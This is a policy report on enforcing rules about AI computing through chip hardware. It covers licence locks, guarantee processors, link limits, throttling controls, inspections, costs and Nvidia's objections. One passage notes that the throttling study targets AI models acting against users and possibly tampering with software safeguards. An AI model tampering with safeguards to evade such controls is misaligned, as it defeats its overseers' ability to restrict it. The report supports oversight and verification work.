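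FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor checks the AI chip's instructions and data against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. For the training permit, the rule might be that a model may not use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without a signed approval. The guarantee processor would count operations during training, share its count with the guarantee processors on other chips in the same run, and block further work at the limit if it had no approval. The developer wouldn't have to show its code or data to an inspector.

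In principle, the count could continue when a developer moves a partly trained model from one provider to another. Each guarantee processor could attach a signed total to the checkpoint before it is moved, and the next provider's chips would continue from that total. A developer might try to remove the signed total and present the checkpoint as ordinary data, so the rules would also need a way to recognise a model that had already been trained.

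Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. If the aim is only to verify past use, the enclosure needs to show evidence of tampering, so that nobody could open many devices without an inspector finding out. To enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before the owner could get round the rules, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could remove the guarantee processor.

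#### From a software change to a new chip

Software is the fastest of the four ways Petrie and Aarne consider for adding these functions. An operator could install it on existing machines, but could also modify or replace it. Secure boot makes firmware harder to alter.

One proposal combines firmware licensing with separate monitoring software and would need no new hardware. The firmware would require a periodically renewed licence, while the software collected evidence about what the chip was doing. The authoriser would renew the licence only after auditors had received satisfactory evidence. An operator could still switch off the monitoring software, but its chips would then stop when the current licence ran out. Of all the proposals, this one probably comes closest to making ordinary software binding on an operator.

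The third option is to add hardware to existing machines. A guarantee processor could go into a spare expansion slot and read the AI chip's memory directly, which Nvidia allows other companies' devices to do. But Nvidia's current version of confidential computing blocks that access, so customers couldn't use both unless that changed. The added hardware could instead replace the network interface controller, the component that connects the chip to other machines. Petrie and Aarne favour this because it would put the guarantee processor directly in the path of the data, and they think a third party might be able to do it without the chip maker. Added hardware may be easier for an owner to disconnect than circuits inside the chip, which is one reason for the enclosure.

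The last option is to design the guarantee processor into the chip or its circuit board. This gives the best security and access to data, but it needs the manufacturer's help, takes the longest and does not cover chips already in service. It also makes outside audits harder unless the guarantee processor is a separate block whose design the manufacturer publishes.

In all four cases, authorised parties could update the rules after installation. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough members of a named group had approved it, and an update could also change the approval rules. Updates remove the main disadvantage of fixing a policy in silicon, but they also let whoever controls them change what the chip's owner is allowed to do.

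Petrie and Aarne note that domestic regulation may not need a system as elaborate as FlexHEG, because a trusted intermediary such as a cloud provider could verify how customers use their chips. An agreement between rival governments might have no such intermediary, because neither side would let the other's companies inspect its most valuable AI work.

### Limits on links between chips

Chips that train a large model together need fast connections, so limiting those connections could stop a buyer from assembling a large cluster while leaving each chip useful by itself. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under the name "Fixed Set", in which high-speed links would work only within an authorised group of chips, called a pod, and a chip outside the pod would get only a slow link. Each chip would need a list of the pod's members and a way to confirm the identity of the chip at the other end of a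 link. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that encrypted connections could provide this confirmation.

Aarne and colleagues discuss limiting communication outside the pod to one gigabyte per second, an idea from a BIS request for comment. Servers with H100s commonly give each chip about 50 gigabytes per second for communication with the rest of the cluster. Sending 140 gigabytes of updates, enough for a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, would take a chip about three seconds at the normal speed and more than two minutes under the limit. With an ordinary training method, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

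Developers can respond to a bandwidth limit by choosing training methods that communicate less. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training used one-hundredth of the usual bandwidth, a bigger reduction than the proposed limit would impose. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can produce models that keep up with the most advanced ones. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without obstructing legitimate scientific computing.

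The US government has nevertheless considered something similar. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, described draft export rules in which even orders below 1,000 chips could need a licence. An exporter could avoid the licence only if the manufacturer monitored how the buyer used the chips and prevented the buyer from linking them. Link limits would help exempt small sales from licensing, which is a more modest use than preventing all unauthorised training. Flaws in the limits would also matter less, because 1,000 chips are too few to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

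### Slowing a chip by degrees

An expired licence normally stops the chip or leaves it almost useless. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a Princeton study, proposes controls that could instead slow the chip by a chosen amount. The study is mainly about AI models that act against their users' wishes and might be able to tamper with software safeguards, but a regulator could use the same controls on a company.

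The controls restrict the chip's memory, because much of an AI chip's work is moving data. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. One reduces the cache's size, another delays its responses and the third limits how often it can respond. The fourth control reduces how many parts of its own fast memory each core can access at once. The effect depends on whether a language model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. The table gives the drop in speed when the cache delay rises to eight times normal, or when any one of the other three resources is cut to an eighth of normal.

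| Control | Drop while reading a prompt | Drop while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 responses | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to each core's memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% drop means the work takes five times as long. To slow a chatbot reliably, an authority would need at least two of the controls, one for each phase. Training, like prompt reading, multiplies large blocks of numbers, so the controls in the first, third and fourth rows would probably slow it too. Ma and Forzani simulated only the use of finished models, so the effect on training needs testing.

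The controls had much less effect on most of the six other programs tested, including scientific and graphics software. A university that runs a language model and other research on one machine might therefore be able to continue the other research while an authority restricted the model. However, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

In the simulations, the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the higher figure to about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated 1,410 million cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be negligible in a training run lasting months.

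Slowing a chip would be useful when the evidence is uncertain. A regulator that suspected a developer of exceeding its permit could halve the speed of the run while it investigated, which would harm the developer less than a complete stop if the suspicion proved wrong. Enforcing a stop order would need a different control, because each of these four still left the chip with at least a fifth of its speed at the strongest setting simulated.

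Ma and Forzani deliberately leave open what would trigger the slowdown. Circuits on the chip might one day do so by classifying a model's behaviour, but this depends on progress in understanding how models work. Otherwise, a trusted authority would send a signed command, and the chip would check the signature much as it would check a licence. Somebody could block that command from reaching an isolated chip, so it might work better to have the chip slow down when its licence expires.

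### What people have built so far

None of these controls is ready to use on AI chips. Ansari reviewed published proposals in April 2026 and rated them on a four-point scale. "Requires R&D" means a control is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has shown a clear way to build it. He based the ratings on the literature rather than his own tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

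| Control | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Secure boot and signing keys on current chips |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | A circuit design on paper |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Designs on paper and a prototype that measures power use |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Counters on the H100 that engineers use for debugging |
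| Link limits built into chips | Speculative | Fast links without the restriction |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype |
| Graded slowing | None, as the study came out later | A simulation of an Nvidia A100 |

By comparison, Ansari rates cloud providers' access controls, export controls and physical inspections as deployable now. He rates licence schemes that build on the security features of current chips as "near-term", so licences are closer to use than the table may suggest. He applies "requires R&D" only to versions that could resist a government that physically holds the hardware.

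The H100's counters are the most obvious starting point for a meter because they already record operations, link traffic, memory use and power. The RAND researchers suggest adding logic that would enforce a maximum set by a licence. But the counters are accessible through the firmware, and their designers didn't expect anyone to falsify them. Ansari thinks the counters could serve domestic regulators dealing with cooperative cloud providers, but that international agreements would need the enclosed guarantee processor.

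Even the better-developed designs raise questions that can only be settled by building a prototype. A guarantee processor that checks everything entering and leaving a chip might slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. CNAS recommends that the US government pay for some of this research. It also suggests that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build controls that their customers might not otherwise want.

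### The software behind the silicon

All these designs need software, even Petrie's off-switches, which do more of the check in fixed circuits than the others. His blocks can verify licences without firmware, but a small controller on the chip would probably have to collect their random numbers and deliver the replies. The authoriser needs a server to sign the licences and a list of who may receive them. Petrie's paper does not cover who the authoriser should be or how it would make decisions.

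*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, has a slow loop and a fast loop. In the slow loop, people make a decision online and turn it into a signed licence with a budget. In the fast loop, the chip subtracts each piece of work from the budget offline. Hardware makes the fast loop difficult to escape, but it can't correct a bad decision in the slow loop. If an official approves the wrong company, or a bug makes the licence server approve everyone, the chip will still run as normal.

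The licence server would check requests against a policy, much as a cloud provider's control plane does. An operator controls its own control plane, but somebody else could run the licence server.

### What a chip can judge for itself

*Resourced Authority* points out that a licence can set limits only in units that the hardware can meter, such as operations or running time. The stop order fits this restriction well because the chip has to track only how much of its allowance is left. It needs no information about the owner, the model or the reason for the order.

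The training permit is harder to enforce. A chip can count its own operations but not those on other chips, so the chips in a run have to combine their totals. A simple counter also can't distinguish training from answering questions. A guarantee processor could check for the calculations that update a model, but reinforcement learning might still be hard to classify because it mixes the two kinds of work.

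A chip needs an outside reference point to enforce the location rule. Foster suggested putting a trusted device, possibly a locked-down iPhone, inside each data centre. A signed reply within 10 microseconds would place a chip within about a mile of the device. The chip could require proof of its location before accepting a new licence, but this check would depend on whoever operated the device or another trusted reference point.

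Applying the customer limit depends almost entirely on information from outside the chip. A chip's own TPP is fixed, but the chip has no record of how many other chips the customer is renting or who owns the customer.

A licence server could require ownership papers before renewing a chip's licence, and the chip would then enforce a decision based on those papers. On rented machines, the regulator would also need the operator's records of which tenant used which chips. If those records hid a restricted customer, the licence would still be valid and the chips would keep working for that customer. If the regulator suspected this and withheld the operator's licences, it would also stop the work of every other tenant on the same machines.

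## What each approach achieves when the operator does not cooperate

Whether a control holds depends on who is trying to get round it and how much they fear discovery. A tenant who rents ten servers for a week cannot open them, while a smuggler who owns the same servers can take them apart at leisure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses a scale of attackers from Aarne and colleagues at CNAS. It runs from those who spend little and are anxious not to get caught, through those who will spend a lot but only in secret, to those who spend very heavily and don't care who finds out.

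The paper adds that chip makers have mostly designed security features to protect a chip's user from thieves and spies. Under rules on AI computing, however, the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip.

The table compares what software, attestation and controls built into the chip can do against five parties.

| Party | Who has the machines | Who can change the software | Software check | Attested check | Embedded control |
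|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The operator | The tenant, but only inside its rented machine | Holds if it runs outside that machine | Shows what firmware and software the machine is running | Adds little |
| Careless operator | The operator | The operator | Works until somebody misconfigures it | Exposes outdated firmware | Keeps working, but a missed renewal stops honest work |
| Operator with a commercial motive | The operator | The operator | Produces records that the operator can falsify | Makes reports hard to forge, but the operator can leave chips out | Limits running time or operations, but can't identify customers |
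| Holder of smuggled chips | The holder | The holder | Nothing | A missing reply | Stops the chip when its licence expires, unless the holder defeats the lock |
| State | The state, or companies under its laws | The state | The state's own word | Useful evidence that a capable state might forge | Hard to defeat on thousands of chips, but open to sabotage at the factory |

Software controls work best against tenants. The main exception is a tenant that rents a whole server, which may be able to alter the firmware and leave the altered version for the next customer. Attestation lets the operator check the firmware before renting the server out again.

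A careless operator may break a rule without meaning to. Someone might leave a new limit in logging mode for months after a trial. Attestation wouldn't catch that mistake, because the limit runs in the control plane rather than on the chips. An embedded licence may be the harshest option for such an operator. Staff who forget to switch on a limit could also forget to renew a licence, and their customers would then lose access to the chips.

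An operator with a commercial motive has the machines, full control of the software and a reason to misuse both. Suppose a restricted company offers to rent 1,000 H100s beyond its limit at $2 an hour each, a contract worth about $17.5 million a year. The operator could enter the customer under a second name, and its own quota software would approve the request. Ansari expects commercial actors to look for weak points in the firmware or the licence-checking software rather than attack the silicon. He thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could, in principle, deal with such attacks. They wouldn't help with the false customer record, because it doesn't involve tampering with the chips.

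### Operators that answer to the law

People who think software is enough need only assume that operators, even dishonest ones, have more to lose than to gain by breaking the rules. A court can reach a large cloud provider's buildings, bank accounts and executives. The provider also doesn't control all the evidence, because its customers keep copies of their bills, the electricity company has meter readings, and the chip maker has sales records. To hide 1,000 H100s, it would have to keep its staff quiet and make all these records agree. On this view, software only has to restrain the customers, because the threat of prosecution or of losing access to new chips restrains the operator.

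For regulation within one country, Ansari rates providers' usage records, customer checks, workload classification and access controls as strong fits, and gives hardware off-switches his lowest score. For a treaty between rival states, he rates off-switches as a strong fit and gives his lowest score to usage records and cloud access controls.

The argument seems right for large providers of rented computing, because an extra $17.5 million a year isn't worth risking their supply of chips. The same sum might tempt a small neocloud that has few assets and expects to fail anyway, so a registered address doesn't make an operator answerable in practice.

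### Developers that run their own data centres

The argument is weaker for an AI developer that owns its data centre, because the company that wants to train the model also runs the control plane. This hardly matters for the customer limit, since there is no customer, or for the location rule, since inspectors can check it by visiting the building. It is a problem for the training permit and the stop order.

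Existing rules mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

Without the operator's cooperation, outsiders can work out how much computing a data centre could have done, but not what the computing was for. If a developer ran 20,000 H100s for a year, neither the chip maker's sales records nor the annual electricity bill would show whether the developer had used them to train a model above the permit's threshold or to answer users' questions.

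A model that nobody outside the company uses is especially easy to hide. Ansari describes a loophole, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. If the developer rented its chips, the provider's bills would include the computing for the teacher, but if it used its own data centre, the only record would be in its own logs.

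A technique called proof-of-learning could make those logs more credible. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats the training for a few of those intervals and checks that the results match the saved copies. Ansari notes that researchers haven't yet proved current versions secure or made them practical for the largest training runs. Even a perfect version could only confirm a run the developer declared. To rule out a secret run, the inspector would also have to account for what every chip was doing the rest of the time.

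Employees could report a secret run. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 briefing paper from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists whistleblower protection among four ways to check developers' claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues are cautious about relying on staff. Their 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, points out that an organisation with a lot at stake can employ only loyal people, or keep inspectors away from anyone who has witnessed a violation.

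A stop order also takes longer to enforce without a provider, because there is no account to suspend. A regulator would have to order the company to stop and then check that it had. A court could impose fines, and officials might have the electricity cut off as a last resort, but a legal dispute could outlast the training run.

The law still gives a regulator influence over a developer that owns its data centre, provided that some of the evidence comes from outside the company. This may not require new chips. European hauliers own their lorries, but the law requires them to carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records drivers' hours. A sealed meter on a data centre's power supply could do a similar job.

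### Chips that leave the operator's hands

The case for hardware is strongest once a chip has been smuggled. The new holder can wipe the servers and install its own software, which removes every rule the first operator applied. It has no contract with the chip maker and may be in a country whose courts won't help. An attested check would go unanswered, but an expired licence would stop the chip wherever it was. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using these licences for chips exported to countries where theft or resale is a particular risk.

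Researchers disagree about how much smuggling there is. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 compute governance paper and said in 2025 that most assessments considered diversion relatively small. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* refers to evidence of large-scale diversion, which the $1 billion worth of chips that reportedly reached China in three months also suggests. Even a small share of world sales may be enough to matter. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips. In one cluster, that many H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months at 30 per cent utilisation.

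It is less clear that a lock would have stopped those chips from working. Nobody has yet sold AI chips with an expiring licence, so the evidence comes from other products, and it is discouraging. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation, and users eventually bypassed the limiter that Nvidia built into some gaming cards to deter cryptocurrency miners.

Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers attacked, replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia likewise does not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia's mining limiter failed early, and the strengthened version the company issued in 2021 did not hold permanently either.

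Neither precedent proves that a licence lock would fail. Vendors designed commercial attestation for guarded, locked buildings, and the mining limiter protected cards that sold for hundreds of dollars. A manufacturer could afford to spend far more on protecting a $30,000 chip, but the reward for defeating the lock would also be far greater. RAND's study of hardware controls, which Ansari quotes, found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that the electron microscopes and ion beams that attackers use to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper. It adds that attacks on larger chips can be harder to carry out but also harder to detect.

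A lock could be useful even if it eventually failed. If smugglers needed two years to defeat it, the chips would probably be at least a generation behind by then. The delay would be less useful if the weakness were in the lock's logic, because one discovery could unlock every chip of the same model.

A bigger limitation is that the chips already sold have no such lock. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to a study that Harack and colleagues cite. Nvidia could perhaps add a licence check to some of them through a firmware update, but someone with smuggled chips would have no reason to install it.

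### Resisting tampering and revealing it

Engineers distinguish between tamper-resistant hardware, which is hard to tamper with, and tamper-evident hardware, which shows when somebody has done so. A safe is tamper-resistant because breaking into it takes time and tools. The seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident because anyone can break it but nobody can easily hide the damage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* defines tamper-resistance as raising the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some attackers, but not all. Tamper-evidence means an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply.

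A device can also react to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when somebody opens the case. The paper warns that false alarms could disrupt large clusters even if they are rare for any one chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 20,000 enclosures would have five or six a day, and each could disable a chip. A seal that only records possible tampering would be much less disruptive, because an inspector could check it later.

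Ansari argues that in agreements between states, governments should aim for tamper-evidence, meaning that an attack on a chip leaves traces, because no chip is likely to resist a determined state. A state has laboratories that can open a chip, read its secrets and edit its circuits, but it can't easily repeat this thousands of times. If a laboratory needed one day for each chip, ten laboratories would take more than five years to alter 20,000. For companies and criminals, Ansari thinks it is enough to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rule.

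Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared material, visit sites, watch them remotely, take environmental samples and study satellite images. They can't physically stop a government from taking uranium out of a plant, but these checks give them a good chance of finding out. Ansari compares a register of AI chips to the accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring of power use to environmental sampling.

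He also describes the limits of the analogy. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, whereas a chip gives off nothing distinctive. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and has no power to shut down their facilities. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. A government can also copy a trained model, which it can't do with uranium.

An inspector who came every six months might find a broken seal only after the forbidden training run had ended. Detecting the break in time would require a device that reports continuously, such as a camera or an electronic sensor.

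Tamper-evidence also works only if someone inspects the chips and the owner cares about being caught. A state that wants to stay in an agreement has reason to care, as does a company that could lose its licence. Someone who keeps smuggled chips in an unknown warehouse won't be inspected and has already broken the law. Only tamper-resistance helps in that case, and it has a weaker record than tamper-evidence.

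Seals can't show whether somebody altered a chip before it left the factory. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from states, because one change to the design could affect a whole production run. Harack and colleagues write that no known technique can check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Under an agreement, the United States therefore couldn't be sure that a control inside a Chinese chip worked as described, and China couldn't be sure that a control inside an Nvidia chip had no undisclosed functions.

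### Inspectors, seals and separate devices on existing chips

Because of this mutual distrust, Harack and colleagues favour putting much of the checking equipment outside the AI chip. A device that only measures power or records network traffic can be much simpler than an AI chip and can be made with older methods, so engineers from both countries could build it together or take samples apart. The report estimates that such devices might be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, while a new mechanism inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the machines in use. It concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within five years if they made a serious effort.

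The process would start with inspectors visiting a declared data centre, listing its chips and checking how they are connected. They could identify each chip by a digital key or a dab of glitter glue. The glue's random pattern is hard to copy, and an inspector can compare it with a photograph on the next visit. Harack and colleagues think such a visit would reveal few secrets, since a person walking through a data centre can see the layout and equipment but not the computing. American and Soviet inspectors worked at more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

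There are too many chips to inspect them all often, so inspectors would return mainly for repairs, random checks and visits requested by the other side. Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If an operator has altered 200 of its 20,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. If it has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. A secret training run would probably need many altered chips, but a spy might need only one, and Harack and colleagues warn that sampling gives little protection in that case.

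Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone had moved or opened the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the entrances through which chips arrive and leave. According to the paper, data centres' existing fences and cameras should be enough for this if both sides can share the monitoring, and the arrangement is feasible in under two years. Inside the building, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

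The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that operators could add to existing machines. Each would detect tampering and send signed readings to a remote verifier. The readings would show how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were calculating.

These measurements could make reports from an operator's own software much more believable. Suppose a developer's scheduler reports that 20,000 chips spent a week answering questions from the public, but the meters show steady power use day and night, and the network monitors show heavy traffic between the chips and very little to the internet. That pattern looks like training. The developer could falsify the scheduler's log in minutes, but to hide the run it would also have to make the readings from several sealed devices match the false log. The mismatch would be a reason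 to send an inspector, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because an innocent explanation is still possible.

For more detailed checks, Harack and colleagues propose a recorder on the network cables that enter and leave each group of chips. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The recorder saves a full copy of the traffic, which stays with the operator.
2. It also computes a hash of the traffic, the short fingerprint used in attestation, and sends only the hash to the other side.
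3. Later, the other side chooses a period to examine. The operator sends the saved data for that period to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. A computer there hashes the data again. If the two hashes match, the operator has handed over the real traffic.
5. The computer runs an agreed test, such as whether the work was part of a large training run, and releases only the result.

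The chips need no special features, so the method could cover older ones. It could also give the training permit a count close to the one an enclosed guarantee processor would keep, without waiting for that processor. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult or expensive the method would be on a large scale. Chips within a group may exchange too much data to record. An operator might also hide information in parts of the traffic that look like random noise. Replacing failed chips would cause delays, because an inspector might have to attend each time somebody opened a sealed group.

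The inspected country would worry about the devices too, because a network recorder would also work well for spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the country physically limit each device to sending only the agreed kind and amount of data. A domestic regulator would face a milder form of the same worry. Harack and colleagues suggest that the regulator could build its own neutral facility and let industry and civil-society groups check it, which might suit developers that run their own data centres but don't want officials reading their code.

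Without controls built into chips, enforcement could still extend to shutting down whole clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If the verifiers couldn't be confident that a cluster was free of forbidden work, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that it stayed off. The draft also lists limits on communication between chips as a way to let companies keep running existing models while preventing new training.

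All of this equipment works only in places that the inspectors know about. A government could keep a secret data centre, which its rivals would have to find through satellite images, unexplained electricity use, intelligence work or gaps in the register of chips. A government could also expel the inspectors, remove the devices and keep using the same machines. An embedded licence could in theory still stop those machines, since the other parties could refuse to renew it. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about whether hardware mechanisms could work between states. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The board thinks the confidential computing in current chips is unlikely to be secure against every state.

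## Costs, speed of change and the danger of misuse

A government that wants to put a rule inside chips has to wait while manufacturers design new ones and data centres buy them.

The usual estimate of that wait comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which estimates that leading chip firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites the same researchers' estimate that it would take a further four years for enough chips to carry the controls. If the firms started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

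Nobody seems to have revised these figures. Ansari repeated them in April 2026, but he was quoting the original estimate, so this adds little evidence for it. The 18-month figure looks optimistic. In a statement from DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, Serge Leef, a programme manager there, said that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if the design had to be secure. On his figures, a secure design could take the full 18 months before anyone manufactured a chip.

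### The chips already in service

Suppose 10 million AI chips are in use when the first chip with built-in controls goes on sale. Also suppose that the number in use doubles every year, every new chip has the controls, and nobody retires an old chip.

| Years since the first controlled chip | Chips in service | With the control | Without it | Controlled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0 | 10 million | 0% |
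| 1 | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 2 | 40 million | 30 million | 10 million | 75% |
| 4 | 160 million | 150 million | 10 million | 94% |

After *n* years, the share of chips with the controls is 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>. This share depends heavily on how fast the number of chips grows. If the number grew by only 25 per cent a year, 59 per cent of chips would have the controls after four years.

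Even at a share of 94 per cent, the 10 million uncontrolled chips are all still running, enough to fill 500 clusters of 20,000 chips. If they were H100s, each cluster could reach the training permit's threshold in about 195 days, and a developer who wanted to avoid the permit would need only one cluster. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000.

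The problem grows while the first controlled chip is being developed. If 10 million chips were in service today and the number doubled every year, about 28 million uncontrolled chips would be running after 18 months of development, and 160 million after four years. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentator's blog post, points out that replacing or retrofitting uncontrolled chips gets harder as manufacturers produce more of them.

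Operators can install software on these machines now, but somebody still has to make them do it. Six months after its general release, Fleet Intelligence probably covered only a small share of Nvidia's chips. The new requirement for foreign neoclouds may raise that share quickly. A cloud provider's own policy engine doesn't have this problem, because every request for a machine already passes through it.

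Firmware could allow some controls to start before new hardware is ready. CNAS suggests starting with a firmware licence on chips bound for countries where resale is likely, then making later chips tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof. It also suggests that governments require the security features before they need them, so that a new rule could take effect as soon as officials wrote it.

However, government action may take as long as the engineering work. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for 19 months when Eastland reported that it was moving closer to passing.

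### Correcting a bad rule

Rules about AI computing can go out of date quickly. According to Ansari, the computing used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, while the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations stays the same until officials change it. He cites researchers who want to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup>. If the doubling continued, the largest training runs would use about 256 times as much computing after four years, which is how long chips with built-in controls might take to become widespread.

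A cloud provider could change a threshold in its policy engine in an afternoon, and test the new value in logging mode first. A threshold wired into silicon would last until the owner scrapped the chip, so most designs set it through a signed licence or a firmware update instead.

Ansari notes that security hardware generally can't switch to a new cryptographic method, so owners have to replace the hardware if someone breaks the old method. A stolen signing key would be almost as bad if the chip accepted only that key. A cloud provider, however, can replace a stolen key on its own servers without touching the chips.

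### What the controls cost and who pays

A check in the control plane runs when a customer asks for machines, so it doesn't slow the calculations. The main cost is probably the staff who trace a customer's owners. Location checks are also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. The larger network that IAPS describes would cost millions of dollars a year.

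Controls inside the chip could cost far more if they slowed it down. If a guarantee processor slowed one million chips by 5 per cent, and each chip cost an assumed $30,000, the owners would lose the equivalent of $1.5 billion of hardware. The real slowdown is unknown and could be much smaller. Added hardware also takes up space and needs cooling.

Cloud providers would pass the cost of customer checks on to all their customers, including the great majority that no rule restricts. With embedded controls, the chip maker would pay for development and try to recover the money from buyers. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by the Standard, notes that the Chip Security Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs. Rewarding chip makers with access to export markets, as CNAS proposes, would save public money, but the government might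 have to relax some existing export controls, for example on sales to lower-risk customers in China.

Large manufacturers could bear the expense more easily. If development cost $500 million, a firm that sold five million chips would need to add $100 to the price of each chip to recover it, while a firm that sold 50,000 would need to add $10,000. In DARPA's 2019 statement, Leef said that start-ups and other small design teams lacked the resources to invest in security as the largest firms did. Requiring embedded controls by law might therefore strengthen Nvidia's position, even though Nvidia opposes them.

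### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia responded in August 2025, about a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives, with a blog post in English and Chinese setting out its objections. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

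In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. His main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. Anyone who gained access to a kill switch, however, could disable every chip it controlled. The flaw would also be permanent, because the chip's owner couldn't remove it. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

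Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

The comparison with Clipper fits a secret override better than a published licence. Clipper's keys gave access to private messages, while a licence key only allows a chip to run. CNAS argues that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and compares an operating licence to a software product key. The owner would know about the licence before buying the chip. But this answers only the complaint about secrecy, since misuse of the control could still harm an owner who knows about it.

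The risk also depends on which chips the control covers. Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs. CNAS would apply controls mainly to the specialised data-centre chips that export rules already cover. Most of those machines would therefore keep working whatever happened to the licences, but a hospital could still lose a service that runs in a data centre.

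Nvidia preferred software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Fifteen months later it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. These companies know about the software, but any that depend on Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse consent. The software still can't stop a chip, so Nvidia has not built the switch that Reber warned about.

The Chinese regulator was worried about location checks as well as shutdowns. According to TRT World, it asked whether they could act as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, but would struggle to prove its denial to buyers who can't fully inspect a finished chip. The suspicion alone may affect sales. When President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

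### What happens if somebody steals the key

Expiring licences limit the damage from a stolen signing key. If chips instead obeyed a signed "off" command, a thief with the key could shut them all down. With licences, the thief could only give chips permission to run. The regulator could no longer enforce the rule, but hospitals and honest companies could carry on working.

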